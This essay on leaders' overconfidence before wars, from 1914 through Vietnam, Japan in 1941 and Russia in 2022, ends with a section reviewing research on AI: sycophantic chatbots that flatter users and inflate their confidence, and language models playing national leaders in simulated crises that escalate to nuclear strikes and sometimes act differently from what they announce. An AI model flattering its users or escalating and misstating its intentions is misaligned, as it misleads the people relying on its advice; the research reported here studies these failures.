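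It is also hard to decide when German leaders crossed their Rubicon. It could have been when they promised to support Austria-Hungary in early July, when Russia mobilised at the end of the month, or much earlier. *The War Council December 1912*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records Moltke telling the Kaiser that month that he considered war "inevitable—the sooner, the better". If he had crossed it by then, he had nineteen months to grow confident, yet he remained full of doubt. The theory will fit almost any sequence of moods if historians can choose the date after reading the documents.

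People can also feel unable to turn back even when they are not optimistic. Lebow (2014) argues in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* that leaders exaggerated the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. He thinks they also overrated their ability to predict events and control risks, which resembles the illusion of control. *The Ambivalence of Learning*, a research project at the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, emphasises honour. It argues that when the Kaiser and Moltke returned from their holidays, they found that Germany could avoid war only by losing face, which they were unwilling to accept.

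### A gamble on an inevitable war

Moltke could want war soon while doubting that Germany would win, because he thought its chances were getting worse. Russia was rearming and speeding up its mobilisation. The General Staff calculated that Germany would have little prospect of victory by 1917 at the latest.

The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a leader values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 0.7. He gives himself a 45 percent chance of winning a war now and a 25 percent chance in three years. If he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that war will come later anyway, waiting is worth

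0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.295,

which is less than the 0.45 he expects from fighting now. He attacks even though he thinks he will probably lose. If he puts the chance of a later war at only 30 percent, waiting is worth 0.565 and he keeps the peace. With these values, the decision changes when he thinks a later war is about 56 percent likely.

A leader like this may be overconfident about the enemy's intentions while judging his own army accurately. Historians disagree about whether Germany's leaders made that mistake. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Stephen Schuker argues that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis thinks their fears do not look unreasonable. Marc Trachtenberg adds that French and Russian leaders also thought about fighting before the balance turned against them, though Schuker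 and Dale Copeland reject the comparison. If Schuker is right, Moltke's certainty that war was coming was overprecision, closer to what Johnson calls negativity bias than to a positive illusion.

Civilian politicians, rather than generals such as Moltke, made the final decisions for war in Germany, France and Britain. Morgan-Owen thinks they either accepted the soldiers' professional authority or felt unable to challenge it. A general who presents a detailed plan for quick victory and keeps most of his doubts private can make his government more confident than he is. In 1914 Germany probably had some leaders who were too sure of victory and others who knew they were gambling.

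A realistic estimate of French and Russian strength might have restrained the officers who expected to beat France in four weeks. But Moltke was already worried about Russia's growing strength, and this made him more eager to fight soon. To change his mind, someone would have had to convince him that Germany could live in peace beside a stronger Russia.

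## Comparisons across wars and crises

Researchers can learn from the archives what leaders believed in 1914, but to find out whether leaders generally overrate their own side, they have to compare many decisions, including decisions not to fight. Some have compared a few wars with crises that ended peacefully, and others have counted how often the states that start wars win them.

### Why wars alone are misleading

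Governments with no bias can still be too optimistic before every war they fight, as the example of A and B showed. This is a selection effect, a distortion from studying only some cases. The invented set below also includes crises that ended without war, which a study of wars leaves out. A and B face each other eight times, each with an even chance of winning. The table gives each side's error about its own chances, with a plus sign for optimism. As in the earlier bargaining example, each side loses the equivalent of 0.10 of the prize by fighting, so they fight only when their errors add up to more than 20 points.

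| Crisis | A's error | B's error | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +10 | +30 | War |
| 2 | +15 | +15 | +30 | War |
| 3 | +10 | −5 | +5 | Peace |
| 4 | −5 | +10 | +5 | Peace |
| 5 | +5 | −15 | −10 | Peace |
| 6 | −10 | +5 | −5 | Peace |
| 7 | −15 | −10 | −25 | Peace |
| 8 | −20 | −10 | −30 | Peace |

Each government's errors add up to zero over the eight crises, so neither is biased. But their estimates were on average 15 points too optimistic before the two wars and 5 points too pessimistic in the six crises that did not lead to war.

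Now suppose that both governments are biased, and that the bias adds 10 points to every estimate in the table. Four crises end in war instead of two, but the average error before a war rises only from 15 points to about 19. It is therefore hard to tell from wars alone whether governments are biased. The average error over all eight crises is a clearer sign, because it is 0 without the bias and 10 with it.

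### Johnson's four cases

In his 2004 book, Johnson compared two crises that led to war, July 1914 and Vietnam, with two that did not, Munich in 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis. He looked for four signs of positive illusions: overestimation of one's own side, underestimation of the enemy, neglect of intelligence, and mutual optimism. He concluded that such illusions helped cause both wars, and that weaker illusions may have allowed leaders to settle the Munich and Cuban crises peacefully. He considers open debate and constitutional checks the main restraints on these illusions.

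This is a better design than a study of wars alone, because its results could have contradicted him. If leaders had been just as optimistic at Munich and over Cuba, their optimism could not explain why only the other two crises became wars. But the table shows the same pattern for unbiased governments, which were optimistic before wars and pessimistic in crises that ended peacefully. His comparison can therefore support the claim that optimism makes war more likely, but not the claim that leaders are too optimistic on average. To support the second claim, he would need crises chosen without regard to how they ended.

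With only four cases, the pattern could also be due to chance. If two of the four crises involved strong illusions for reasons unrelated to war, those would still be the two wars one time in six. The crises differed in other ways too. For example, only the leaders of 1962 faced an opponent who could destroy their cities with nuclear weapons. Johnson also knew how each crisis had ended when he judged how realistic its leaders had been.

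At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain's military chiefs had told him that nothing Britain and France could do would stop Germany from overrunning the country. British officials also feared that German bombers would kill hundreds of thousands of civilians, although the German air force was not yet capable of such a campaign. So Britain may have kept the peace partly because its leaders were too pessimistic about a war.

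In his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Johnson later explained Munich by another kind of error, misjudging an opponent's motives. According to Darwinian Business' *Strategic Instincts, by Dominic Johnson* (2021), he argues that Chamberlain attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's situation, such as its grievances over the Treaty of Versailles, and kept giving Hitler the benefit of the doubt as evidence against him mounted. Most people make the opposite mistake of attributing other people's actions too readily to their character.

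Johnson's two accounts are compatible, because a leader can be cautious about his own army and naive about his enemy. But in the earlier book Johnson treats Munich as a case where reduced illusions helped to prevent war, and in the later one as a disastrous policy. The peace lasted only eleven months, so whether Munich counts as a peaceful case depends on how long a period the historian considers. Owen and Davidson, who diagnosed Chamberlain with hubris syndrome, evidently saw more self-confidence in him than Johnson did.

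The later book defends overconfidence as well as criticising it. According to New Books Network's *Strategic Instincts*, its thesis is that biases, in moderation, can bring political and strategic success. Johnson's main example is George Washington, who persevered against Britain when his cause looked hopeless. Blumstein (2021) explains in *Leveraging evolved instincts* that Johnson credits Washington's extreme confidence with the American victory, but also notes that others have blamed Britain's defeat on British overconfidence. The difference, in his view, is that the British dismissed the Americans and did not press forward when they could have destroyed them. That may be right, but a theory that links overconfidence to both victory and defeat cannot predict either unless it specifies beforehand which kind of overconfidence leads to which.

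### Vietnam

Vietnam fits Johnson's thesis less well than his comparison requires, because many of the Americans who took their country to war doubted they would win. In early 1964 the United States was funding, equipping and advising South Vietnam's forces against a communist insurgency directed from the North. The historian Fredrik Logevall writes in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004) that officials had agreed by that spring that this policy no longer had a reasonable chance of success. They expected the communists to take over, probably within months, unless America intervened more actively, but they hoped to delay this intervention until after the November presidential election.

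President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, after an attack on American troops at Pleiku, and sent combat troops the next month. In a memorandum of 7 February, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended sustained bombing and estimated its odds of success as "somewhere between 25% and 75%". Bundy thought the policy would be worthwhile even if it failed. On 26 February Johnson told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara by telephone that nothing would be as bad as losing, but that he saw no way of winning.

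These doubts continued as the war grew. In a July 1965 letter quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (1983), Bundy reminded the president that his advisers had all had "grave objections" to sending large ground forces. They had accepted the deployments as a communist victory came closer. In December McNamara told the president that the chance of a military solution was between one in three and one in two. Bundy and McNamara gave these estimates in private and before the outcome was known, so they are much better evidence than speeches. A range from 25 to 75 percent is also the opposite of overprecision.

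Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, concludes that top officials knew escalation in Vietnam would probably bring a long and costly stalemate. Downes argues that President Johnson feared withdrawal would cause a political backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of social reform. Polls gave him some reason to worry. In December 1964, 58 percent of Americans wanted to stand by South Vietnam or bomb the North, and only 20 percent wanted to negotiate and leave. Johnson and his advisers also thought that abandoning an ally would damage America's reputation and encourage aggression elsewhere.

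A leader in this position can choose war without expecting to win it. Suppose he thinks that losing South Vietnam would do 0.60 of damage, that a war would cost 0.20, and that it has a 40 percent chance of saving the country. If he fights, he expects to lose

0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56,

which is slightly better than the 0.60 he would lose by withdrawing. His estimate of victory could be perfectly accurate and the decision could still be a mistake. If the war really costs 0.40, fighting loses him 0.76. If losing South Vietnam would do only 0.30 of damage, fighting loses him 0.38 and he should withdraw.

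American leaders seem to have made both errors. The president eventually sent more than 500,000 troops, and about 58,000 Americans died. An article on the history website Not Even Past observes that leaders rarely re-examined the assumptions behind escalation. A CIA study did so in September 1967 and found that other countries would not fall to communism one after another if North Vietnam won. Two months later McNamara told the president that he no longer believed America could achieve its objectives, according to World Politics Review's *LBJ, Vietnam and the Political Costs of Fighting a Hopeless War*. The president neither withdrew nor sent enough forces to try to win.

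American leaders were also optimistic. In July 1965 McNamara wrote that his plan for sending more troops had "a good chance of achieving an acceptable outcome". Five months later he gave the president much worse odds. His strategy of gradually increasing the bombing assumed that America could convince North Vietnam's leaders that they could not win, and so bring them to negotiate. This overestimated America's control over an enemy's decisions. Policymakers also quoted the parts of intelligence reports that supported them and ignored the qualifications.

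Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, questions whether the United States started the Vietnam War, because its leaders saw themselves as responding to an attack. He agrees with Downes that the president judged the odds of victory roughly correctly. If so, only one of Dominic Johnson's two wars, the First World War, remains an example of leaders who were confident of winning, and the evidence for it is mixed. Vietnam better supports a different claim, that leaders misjudge how much they would lose by fighting a war or by avoiding it.

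### How often initiators win

Other researchers count every war above a certain size instead of choosing cases. If states that start wars usually lose them, they are probably misjudging something. *Beginners and Winners* (Wang and Ray, 1994) covers wars involving great powers since 1495. *Is War Rational?* (Lindley and Schildkraut) covers 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

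| Period | Initiators' wins in great-power wars (Wang and Ray) | Initiators' wins in all large wars (Lindley and Schildkraut) |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century, from 1495 | 56% | – |
| 17th century | 52% | – |
| 18th century | 53% | – |
| 19th century | 74% | 73% |
| 20th century, to 1991 | 67% | 43% |
| 1946–1991 only | – | 33% |

Wang and Ray thought such varied rates gave some support both to those who consider war a rational choice and to those who blame miscalculation. Lindley and Schildkraut went further, inferring that miscalculation has become more common. They assumed that states start wars to win, so a state that starts a war and fails to win it must have miscalculated.

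Part of the difference in the table comes from who counts as the initiator. Two standard databases name different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars. One lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it records whichever state took the first military action. Lindley and Schildkraut usually chose the state that wanted to change the existing situation. Initiators' success rate after 1900 ranges from 38 to 53 percent under other definitions of initiator and victory. It is lower than the nineteenth-century rate under every definition they tried. It is also always below Wang and Ray's 67 percent, so the choice of wars probably matters as well.

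Slightly more than half of the fall in initiators' win rate since the nineteenth century comes from a rise in draws and wars with unclear results. Lindley and Schildkraut refer to a 67 percent "loss rate" since 1945, but their own figures show that this combines the 39 percent of wars that initiators lost with the 28 percent that were draws or had unclear results. A government that attacks and settles for a compromise may have got roughly what it expected.

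A war that ended in clear defeat may still have been a reasonable gamble. Lindley and Schildkraut accept that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, may have attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting a military victory, hoping that the war would create international pressure for the return of lost territory. They reply that such cases are unusual and that luck should not favour defenders more in one century than in another. Their point about luck is reasonable, but the kind of gamble that leaders take could have changed. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow compiled a set of wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, and concluded that most came from a desire for standing. Leaders who fight for prestige may accept worse odds than those who fight for territory.

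Lindley and Schildkraut also found that relative strength predicts victory only weakly. Initiators at least three times as strong as their opponents won 62 percent of their wars. Those with a smaller advantage did slightly worse than initiators that were weaker than their opponents. If the result of a war is this hard to predict, even unbiased leaders will often misjudge it, and many defeats will be weak evidence of bias.

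The main weakness of all these figures is that they record results but not expectations. Initiators who win 74 percent of their wars are overconfident if they put their chances at 95 percent, but underconfident if they put them at 60. *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* (Nevin 1996) comes a little closer to measuring confidence. Using wars from 1495 to 1990, Nevin found that states started a larger share of their wars after a series of victories and a smaller share after a series of defeats. They also started their next war sooner after winning. Success may have made them overconfident, or they may have reasonably concluded that their armies were good.

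### Winning at an unexpected cost

A state that wins most of its wars can still be overconfident about how long a war will last or how much it will cost. Suppose it correctly expects to win nine wars in ten, each over a prize worth 1, but expects each war to cost 0.10 when the real figure is 0.50. It expects an average net gain of 0.80 per war but gets 0.40. It will therefore reject a settlement worth 0.60, even though settling would leave it better off on average than fighting.

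Statistical studies miss this kind of error because most of them define the winner as the side that better achieved its military goals, Reiter explains. By this standard the Soviet Union won its war against Finland in 1939–40. Soviet leaders had expected to win within a few weeks, but the war lasted fifteen weeks and killed more than 100,000 of their soldiers. Reiter also counts Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 as a victory, because Israel took the territory it wanted and drove the Palestine Liberation Organization out of Beirut. But the Israeli cabinet had approved an advance of only forty kilometres, and Israeli troops stayed in southern Lebanon until 2000. The difference between the approved plan and the outcome was not entirely a mistake, since Defence Minister Ariel Sharon had wanted a larger war from the start.

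Reiter defends the military standard on practical grounds. Historians can usually agree on who captured a city, but not on whether the war was worthwhile, and their answer may change every few years. Measuring overconfidence, however, requires comparing the losses and length that leaders expected with the actual losses and length. For most of the wars in these databases, nobody has compiled those expectations.

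### Do democracies judge their chances better?

In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam found that democracies have won about 80 percent of the wars they fought. One reason they give is that elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they start only wars they are confident of winning. Another is that a free press and officers who can speak openly give elected leaders better information. If so, democratic institutions reduce overconfidence.

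Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is one of Reiter's examples. Israeli leaders felt gravely threatened, and their commanders were certain of victory. The cabinet voted 12 to 2 for war, and Israel won in six days. Johnson considers it very dangerous for leaders to fear an enemy and also be confident of beating it, but in this case the confidence was justified.

A high success rate could also come entirely from the first reason, caution about losing office. A leader who fights only when he has a 90 percent chance of winning will win a far larger share of his wars than one who fights at 55 percent, even if both judge their chances perfectly. The success rate cannot show which leader is less biased. Downes disputes the pattern itself. When he counts draws as a possible outcome, the link between democracy and victory is no longer statistically significant. Reiter and Stam have published replies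 to this and other criticisms of their statistics.

### Tests of mutual optimism

Mutual optimism is hard to test because nobody can observe what leaders believe, so researchers look for situations in which two governments must have had different information. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances in a 2016 study, because a state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises. Suppose state A would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war against state B alone, but a secret ally raises that chance to 75 percent. B can see only A's own army, so it still thinks A's chance is 50 percent. This 25-point gap is large enough to prevent a deal in the bargaining example.

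Bas and Schub concluded that mutual optimism of this kind is a significant cause of conflict, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*. Neither government in the example is biased, however, since A is right about its chances and B has drawn a reasonable conclusion from what it can see. The study therefore supports Fearon's explanation of war, which relies on private information, more directly than Johnson's.

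David Lindsey found another test in the age of sail, when an admiral could often avoid a battle by sailing away. If both admirals can leave, they will fight only when both think it worthwhile. The one with the weaker fleet must believe he has some advantage that the numbers of ships and guns do not show, so those numbers should predict the winner poorly. When only one side can leave, the other has to fight however weak it is, and the numbers should predict the winner well.

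Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) describes Lindsey's study of every British naval battle between squadrons from 1650 to 1833. Visible strength was much less useful for predicting the winner when both sides could have left. This supports the idea that mutual optimism leads to fighting, but it fits poorly with the view that the optimism is an illusion. If the admirals with visibly weaker fleets had merely been vain, they would have lost, and visible strength would have predicted the results. They seem to have had real advantages, perhaps better crews. Alternatively, admirals who could leave may have fought mainly when the fleets were closely matched, which would make any battle harder to predict. The finding also may not apply to cabinets planning a war, because they cannot see the enemy as an admiral can when he decides whether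 to fight that afternoon.

### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 although its officials had forecast defeat in a long war. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer in response to its expansion. On 31 July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan had enough oil for two years, or eighteen months if it went to war, and that he was not certain of victory. In August the Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising young officials and officers, simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. War Minister Hideki Tojo heard the results and replied that real wars do not go according to plan.

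Some of Japan's leaders were more hopeful. In September 1941 the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the emperor that he expected to conquer South-East Asia in about three months. Hirohito reminded him that in 1937 he had promised to settle the war in China in one month, and that four years later it had not ended.

Reiter calls the attack on Pearl Harbor a long shot that Japan took in desperation. Its leaders thought they would grow weaker every month without oil, and they considered it unacceptable to withdraw from China, as the United States wanted. Like Moltke in 1914, they preferred poor odds now to worse odds later. RSIS mentions research that attributes the decision partly to loss aversion. Lindley and Schildkraut describe a similar disagreement among historians. Scott Sagan argues that Japan weighed its options rationally, while Saburo Ienaga blames extreme militarism.

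Johnson nevertheless includes Japan in his list of overconfident states because it underestimated the United States. Japan did underestimate American willpower, but not American industry, since its planners knew how much more steel and oil the Americans produced. They hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that Americans would then lose the will to fight, so that Japan could negotiate and keep much of what it had taken. The surprise attack instead strengthened Americans' will to fight. Because the plan could succeed only if the Americans gave up, it was tempting to believe that they would, much as Snyder says planners come to see what is necessary as possible.

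### Russia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a stronger example of overconfidence. Russia had planned to overrun the country in ten days and to be ready to annex it by August, according to a study of the first five months co-written by a Ukrainian general and published that November by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. On the third day of the invasion, a Russian state news agency published an article celebrating victory, then removed it. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and had left northern Ukraine by early April.

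A plan for a quick victory does not prove that its planners expected one, as the German plans of 1914 show. But Germany called up millions of men at once, whereas Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine, a country of about 40 million people, with fewer than 200,000 troops in February 2022 and did not order a large call-up of reservists until September. If he had thought a long war likely, he would have had good reason to prepare more soldiers for it.

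He also had evidence that Ukrainians would resist. In a December 2021 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, a third of respondents said they would take up arms if Russian troops entered their town. But Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, almost without fighting, suggested that they might not resist. Secrecy reduced the chance that anyone would correct the plan. According to RUSI, even senior members of Russia's general staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and many units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border.

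In a commentary for RSIS, Johnson treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a clear case of positive illusions combined with an exaggerated fear of NATO. He argues that Russia overrated its logistics, manpower and control over events, and underrated Ukraine's resolve, Western sanctions and Western support for Ukraine. But he acknowledges that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. Like the outsiders who expected Russia to beat Japan in 1904, they had no reason to flatter Russia. Much of the error must therefore have had causes other than positive illusions, such as judging armies by their size and equipment.

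Russia's leaders still had less excuse than foreign analysts for misjudging the Russian army, because they could have inspected it. It is not yet clear whether they were misled by vanity or by subordinates who told them what they wanted to hear. The documents that could settle this are in Moscow, and much of what outsiders know comes from Ukrainian officials, captured papers and Western intelligence agencies.

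### Wars begun in 2025 and 2026

The record is thinner still for wars that began in 2025 and 2026, because most of the evidence of what the attackers expected comes from public statements and briefings to journalists. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the operation would continue for as many days as it took. The fighting stopped after twelve days, but his statement cannot be checked against that result, because it would have been equally true of a war that lasted a year. Historians cannot say how long Israel's leaders expected the war to last until they can read what ministers and commanders told each other before the attack.

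## Experiments on AI advice and AI models in simulated crises

Armed forces already use AI in war. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used a system called Maven in the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A leader can also ask an AI model whether to start a war, which is a much broader question than finding targets. Researchers have studied how AI advice affects the people who receive it, how well AI models forecast world events, and what the models do when they play national leaders.

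### Advice that agrees with the user

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to agree with or flatter their users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Researchers call this sycophancy. Saddam Hussein's officials flattered him because they were afraid of him, but a chatbot could give similar flattery to a leader whose officials are not afraid.

An invented example shows how agreement can raise confidence without adding information. A minister thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a war plan is sound, and asks an adviser for three comments on it. Each comment from an honest adviser has a 60 percent chance of favouring the plan if it is sound and a 40 percent chance if it is not. Three favourable comments from an honest adviser should therefore raise the minister's estimate to 84 percent. A sycophantic adviser makes three favourable comments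 whether or not the plan is sound, so the estimate should stay at 60 percent. A minister who mistakes a sycophantic adviser for an honest one will be overconfident by 24 percentage points, even if he reasons perfectly.

In a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that AI that flatters or agrees with its users can make them overconfident. Good advice should also make people surer of a correct answer, so to identify overconfidence an experiment has to measure accuracy as well as confidence.

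*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 online participants tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from an AI. Some received feedback that tended to confirm their guesses, some received feedback that tended to disprove them, and others used an unmodified GPT model. The researchers recorded who found the rule and how each person's confidence changed. They predicted that confirming feedback would raise confidence even among people who never found the rule. They also expected the unmodified model to raise confidence, as earlier work by Rathje and others had suggested.

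Sycophancy may also make people less willing to settle a dispute. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two studies that tested this. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical personal conflict, followed by an AI response that either affirmed the user's actions or reflected what most people thought of those actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. As the title indicates, sycophantic AI made people less inclined to behave considerately and more inclined to depend on the AI.

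Quarrels between friends differ greatly from quarrels between states, but if a government's advisers responded in the same way, sycophancy could make a compromise harder to reach without changing anyone's estimate of who would win a war.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People can also rely on a machine's output more than its record justifies, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. Both have contributed to military accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated systems helped cause three deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification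 of the plane as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both errors on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually saw a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment used no real AI. The researchers randomly varied the adviser's identity, how thoroughly it had supposedly been tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

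Participants who received a recommendation changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI trust it too much because they do not yet know its limits. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is worse than one's own judgement, and this measure combines good changes with bad ones.

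People who did well in five practice rounds were also less willing to change their answers. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. The high scorers had good reason to trust themselves, because they had seen their results. A leader who merely believes he has good judgment may be just as reluctant to switch. If so, the most overconfident leaders would benefit least from accurate advice.

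In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The first two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable members of the public |
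|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to follow the AI when it was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent. Adjusting for practice scores was important because cadets were much better at the task. Members of the public did little better in practice than if they had guessed, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser.

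Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Members of the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, so greater familiarity with AI by 2025 is another possible explanation.

The researchers interpret the second row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their total for the cadets, 516 rounds, almost exactly matches the 519 easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). The count therefore probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. If so, many of the people classed as averse to algorithms had no reason to change their answer.

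No participant in either experiment was asked to judge the strength of an army. Automation bias would make a government overrate its own side only if the model's estimate was too favourable. If an accurate model predicted defeat, a leader who trusted it too readily could still make a better decision than one who dismissed it.

### Forecasting world events

AI models' forecasts of world events improved quickly in 2026. In February the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still better than AI models, but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "matched" here means the difference was not statistically significant.

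On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

The best AI forecasting systems add tools to ordinary language models. Some use models from several companies to gather evidence on different parts of a question and debate the answer. They can also do far more research than a person. Telling the Future, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. But he compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI systems are as good as human forecasters. He also writes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

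A forecaster can win a tournament and still be overconfident. Suppose five unrelated events each have an 80 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster gives each event that probability while another is certain of all five. There is a 33 percent chance that all five will happen, in which case the overconfident forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and beats the accurate one, who scores 0.04. Over many such sets, the overconfident forecaster would do worse, averaging 0.20 to the accurate one's 0.16. With hundreds of entrants, some near the top may be both overconfident and lucky. Asking more questions reduces this problem, but comparing stated probabilities with results is still a better test of calibration than a ranking.

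Tournament questions also differ from the ones a leader faces before a war. He needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if he attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected the models to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, but thought they were still worse at it than the best human forecasters.

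Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the leader who asks for it. Suppose the leaders of country A ask, "If A attacks B, will A win?" An outside forecaster may reason that they would attack only if they had a secret advantage, such as a new weapon or ally, and so put A's chance of victory at 70 percent. If A's leaders know that they have no such advantage, their real chance is lower, and accepting the forecast would make them overconfident.

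According to Hindustan Times, companies test AI forecasters by giving a model only the information available before a past event, seeing what it predicts, then clearing its memory and trying again with different instructions. A government could use this method, which is impossible with people, to test a model on past crises without the hindsight that affects historians. It would work only for crises more recent than the model's training data, since a model that has learned how the First World War ended cannot give an unbiased forecast of it.

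### Language models as national leaders

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential studies of language models from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of them escalated conflicts, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

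Escalation alone does not show that a model overrated its strength. A player may attack because it predicts an easy win, because it predicts waiting will be worse, or because the rules reward attacks.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The models played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

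On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one model reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure can include threats as well as strikes, because Payne ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

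Each turn, the models received a summary of both sides' forces, so they did not have to estimate their own strength. In one summary, a model had 39 percent of the two sides' combined conventional power and 57 percent of their combined nuclear power. The experiment therefore could not show whether a model would overrate its own army when given incomplete or flattering reports, as a real leader might.

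### How the rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's game, the side that took the more extreme action on a turn usually gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side that gained enough territory won immediately. For example, a side that made a concession while its opponent began a ground offensive lost territory, and a side that answered a conventional attack with a limited nuclear strike usually gained it. Combat also wore down both armies, but a model that escalated to win was often playing well by these rules. The rules also penalized concessions, which may help to explain why no model offered one.

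The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failure to act first meant certain destruction. In another, several allies would defect if the leader backed down. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that praised unpredictability while playing him was partly following its instructions.

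Payne replies that the instructions cannot have determined the models' behaviour, because models given the same instructions behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself, for example, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would escalate in a game that rewarded compromise.

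Deadlines also seemed to matter. The win records in the table exclude games that models played against themselves, but the last column covers all 21 games. That column gives each model's average error in predicting its opponent's next action, in points on a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war).

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Average prediction of the opponent's action |
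|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 43 points too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 55 points too high |

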